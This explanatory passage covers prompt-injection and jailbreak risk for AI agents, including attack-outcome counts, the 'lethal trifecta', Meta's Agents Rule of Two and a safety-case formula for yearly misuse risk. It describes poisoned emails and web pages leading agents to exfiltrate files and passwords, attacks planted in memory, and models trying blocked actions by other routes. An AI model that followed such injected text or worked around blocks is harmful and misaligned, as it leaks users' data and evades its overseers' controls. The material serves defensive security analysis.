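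Suppose a tester sends the office assistant 100 injections asking for the salary file. The model refuses 70 times, starts but gives up 10 times, and tries to send the file 20 times. A rule against outside addresses blocks 15 of those messages, so 5 get through. The success rate is 5%, but the company can see from the four outcomes that the rate could rise to 20% if someone removed the rule.

The outcomes show where an attack stopped, but not always why. Hermes marks messages from other agents as untrusted before the model reads them. When Han replaced this warning with neutral wording, an attack that had never succeeded against one model worked in 12 of 20 runs. His scheme credits refusals to the model, but here they depended on a label that the software added. A block may also not end the attack, because models often tried to complete the blocked action another way.

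Han designed the attacks to produce all four outcomes, so the 27% is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. An automated judge classified each result twice. The two classifications matched in 89.6% of cases, and people decided the rest. The method can help a developer choose which layer to improve, but Han's experiments don't test whether it predicts real attacks.

### Three ingredients that should not meet

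A company can also use a simple rule to decide what to allow. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker's text could then make the agent find private data and send it out. The office assistant has all three, and removing any one would prevent this kind of theft, even if the model is easy to deceive.

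Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the idea and also uses an email assistant as its example. As reposted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The third property covers more than data theft, including actions such as deleting files. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, notes that a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project, inspired the rule. The post welcomes the rule as a hard boundary that doesn't depend on anyone solving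 prompt injection.

Successful demonstrations show that the danger is real, but not how often attackers target agents with all three ingredients or how many of those attacks fail. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describe, for example, an attack by the security company PromptArmor on Google's programming tool Antigravity. A poisoned web page got the agent to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser.

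The main practical objection is that people want agents that combine these abilities. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that the problem restricts many of the tasks companies have in mind. An office assistant that can't read outside email, can't search files or can't send messages lacks one of the features people would buy it for. Companies also keep giving agents more freedom. The 2026 version of Willison's list, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, records that Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on several plans.

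Meta's diagram of its rule labels every pair of properties "Safe", but an agent with no private data that reads untrusted pages and posts to a company's public website could publish whatever an attacker wants. The rule also applies only within a single session, which leaves a gap if the agent has a memory. Han found that an attack which had always failed against one agent succeeded in 7 of 20 runs after he added the memory of an earlier successful attack. An assistant might therefore save an attacker's instruction while reading email in one session, then follow it in a later session when it can search files and send messages.

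The rule also treats each property as either present or absent. It treats an assistant that can read one private document the same as one that can read a million, and it doesn't account for how many attempts a successful attack requires. It helps identify a dangerous design, but it can't rank two designs that both break it.

### From jailbreak time to yearly risk

To compare such designs, an analyst has to combine the chance that an attack succeeds with the damage a success would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) does this for jailbreaks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low in a particular setting. The paper's example concerns people with little expertise who might use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm, so the attacker is the user rather than the sender of an email.

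Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how much time each member spends evading safeguards and how many useful answers they get. The developer doesn't ban accounts during the main test, because repeated bans would disrupt it. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the main test's results. The developer combines the results into a curve E(r), the time needed to evade safeguards for r requests.

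The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts at harm per year, each a project lasting more than two weeks and not a single try at a jailbreak. D is the average damage if one succeeds, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. Safeguards reduce the risk by slowing people down. If someone without safeguards would make Q requests a day, then

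p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q).

In other words, a person with safeguards in the way reaches the same chance of success, but later. (The published formula for the risk with no assistant uses the probability for an assistant without safeguards, apparently a misprint.)

Suppose 100 people a year attempt some harm that costs $10 million per success. Eighty would give up after 30 days and the other 20 after 90. With safeguards, people must spend two days on evasion for each day of useful requests, so 90 days with safeguards achieves as much as 30 days without them, and 30 days as much as ten. An assistant without safeguards gives people a 4% chance of success after ten days. The other chances are in the table.

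| Situation | Chance after 30 days | Chance after 90 days | Expected successes per year | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 3% | 1.4 | $14 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20% | 50% | 26.0 | $260 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 4% | 20% | 7.2 | $72 million |

With safeguards, the assistant adds $58 million to the damage that would occur each year anyway, compared with $246 million without them. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer set a limit on this added risk and release the assistant only if the estimate is below it.

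Experts guess most of the inputs, including the number of attempts, the damage, how long people persist and their chance of success without AI. They also use tests of the assistant's abilities to estimate how much it would help without safeguards. The red team measures only the time needed to evade safeguards, and the developer must extrapolate even that. If there were 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, the added damage in the example would be $580 million, however carefully the red team had worked. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

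They also list six assumptions, some of which they say are false, but they say a developer can make all of them cautious. One is that attempts at harm are independent. A jailbreak published online would break this assumption because it would save time for everyone at once. The safety case therefore requires the developer to keep testing after release and to fix the problem within a month if the risk is about to exceed the limit. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. The authors chose the month arbitrarily and leave harms that happen much faster as an open problem. Theft through an office assistant is one such harm, since a single message can leak a file in seconds.

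### When the easier target is the safer one

A simpler version of the calculation works for the office assistant. In a made-up example, assistant A uses a model that is hard to deceive, but it can search every company file and send messages to anyone. Assistant B's model is ten times as easy to deceive, but it can search only one project folder, and its software checks recipients before a message is sent. Each assistant receives 1,000 emails a year that contain hidden instructions to leak files.

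| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an email deceives the model | 0.2% | 2% |
| Share of the resulting messages that the software blocks | 0% | 90% |
| Expected leaks per year | 2 | 2 |
| Damage per leak | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $1,000,000 | $40,000 |

A test of the two models alone would favour A, but B's expected damage is 25 times lower. The tool counts wouldn't show this difference, since both assistants can read, search, draft and send, which gives each a weighted count of 5. The four-way outcome would show that B's software blocks most of the messages, but the company would also have to know what is in the files to see that a leak from B does less damage.

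B would still be safer if attackers found a way around every block. It would then have 20 leaks a year and expected damage of $400,000. But if the project folder held plans for a merger and each leak cost $1 million, B's expected damage would be $2 million even with the blocks working, and A would be the safer choice.

The attacker's costs can widen the difference. Each assistant leaks once per 500 emails on average. If an email costs the attacker $10 to prepare and send, a leak costs $5,000 on average. If A's files would sell for $50,000 and B's for only $2,000, attacking A would make a large profit and attacking B would lose money. Attackers motivated by profit might therefore leave B alone, although its model is easier to deceive.

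Limiting what the assistant can reach matters most against persistent attackers, who will probably get a leak from either assistant eventually. The first leak from B costs $20,000, compared with $500,000 from A, however many emails it takes.

B keeps its advantage only while its restrictions remain in place. If B gained access to all the files and lost its check on recipients, it would have 20 leaks a year at $500,000 each. Its expected damage would be $10 million a year, ten times as much as A's.
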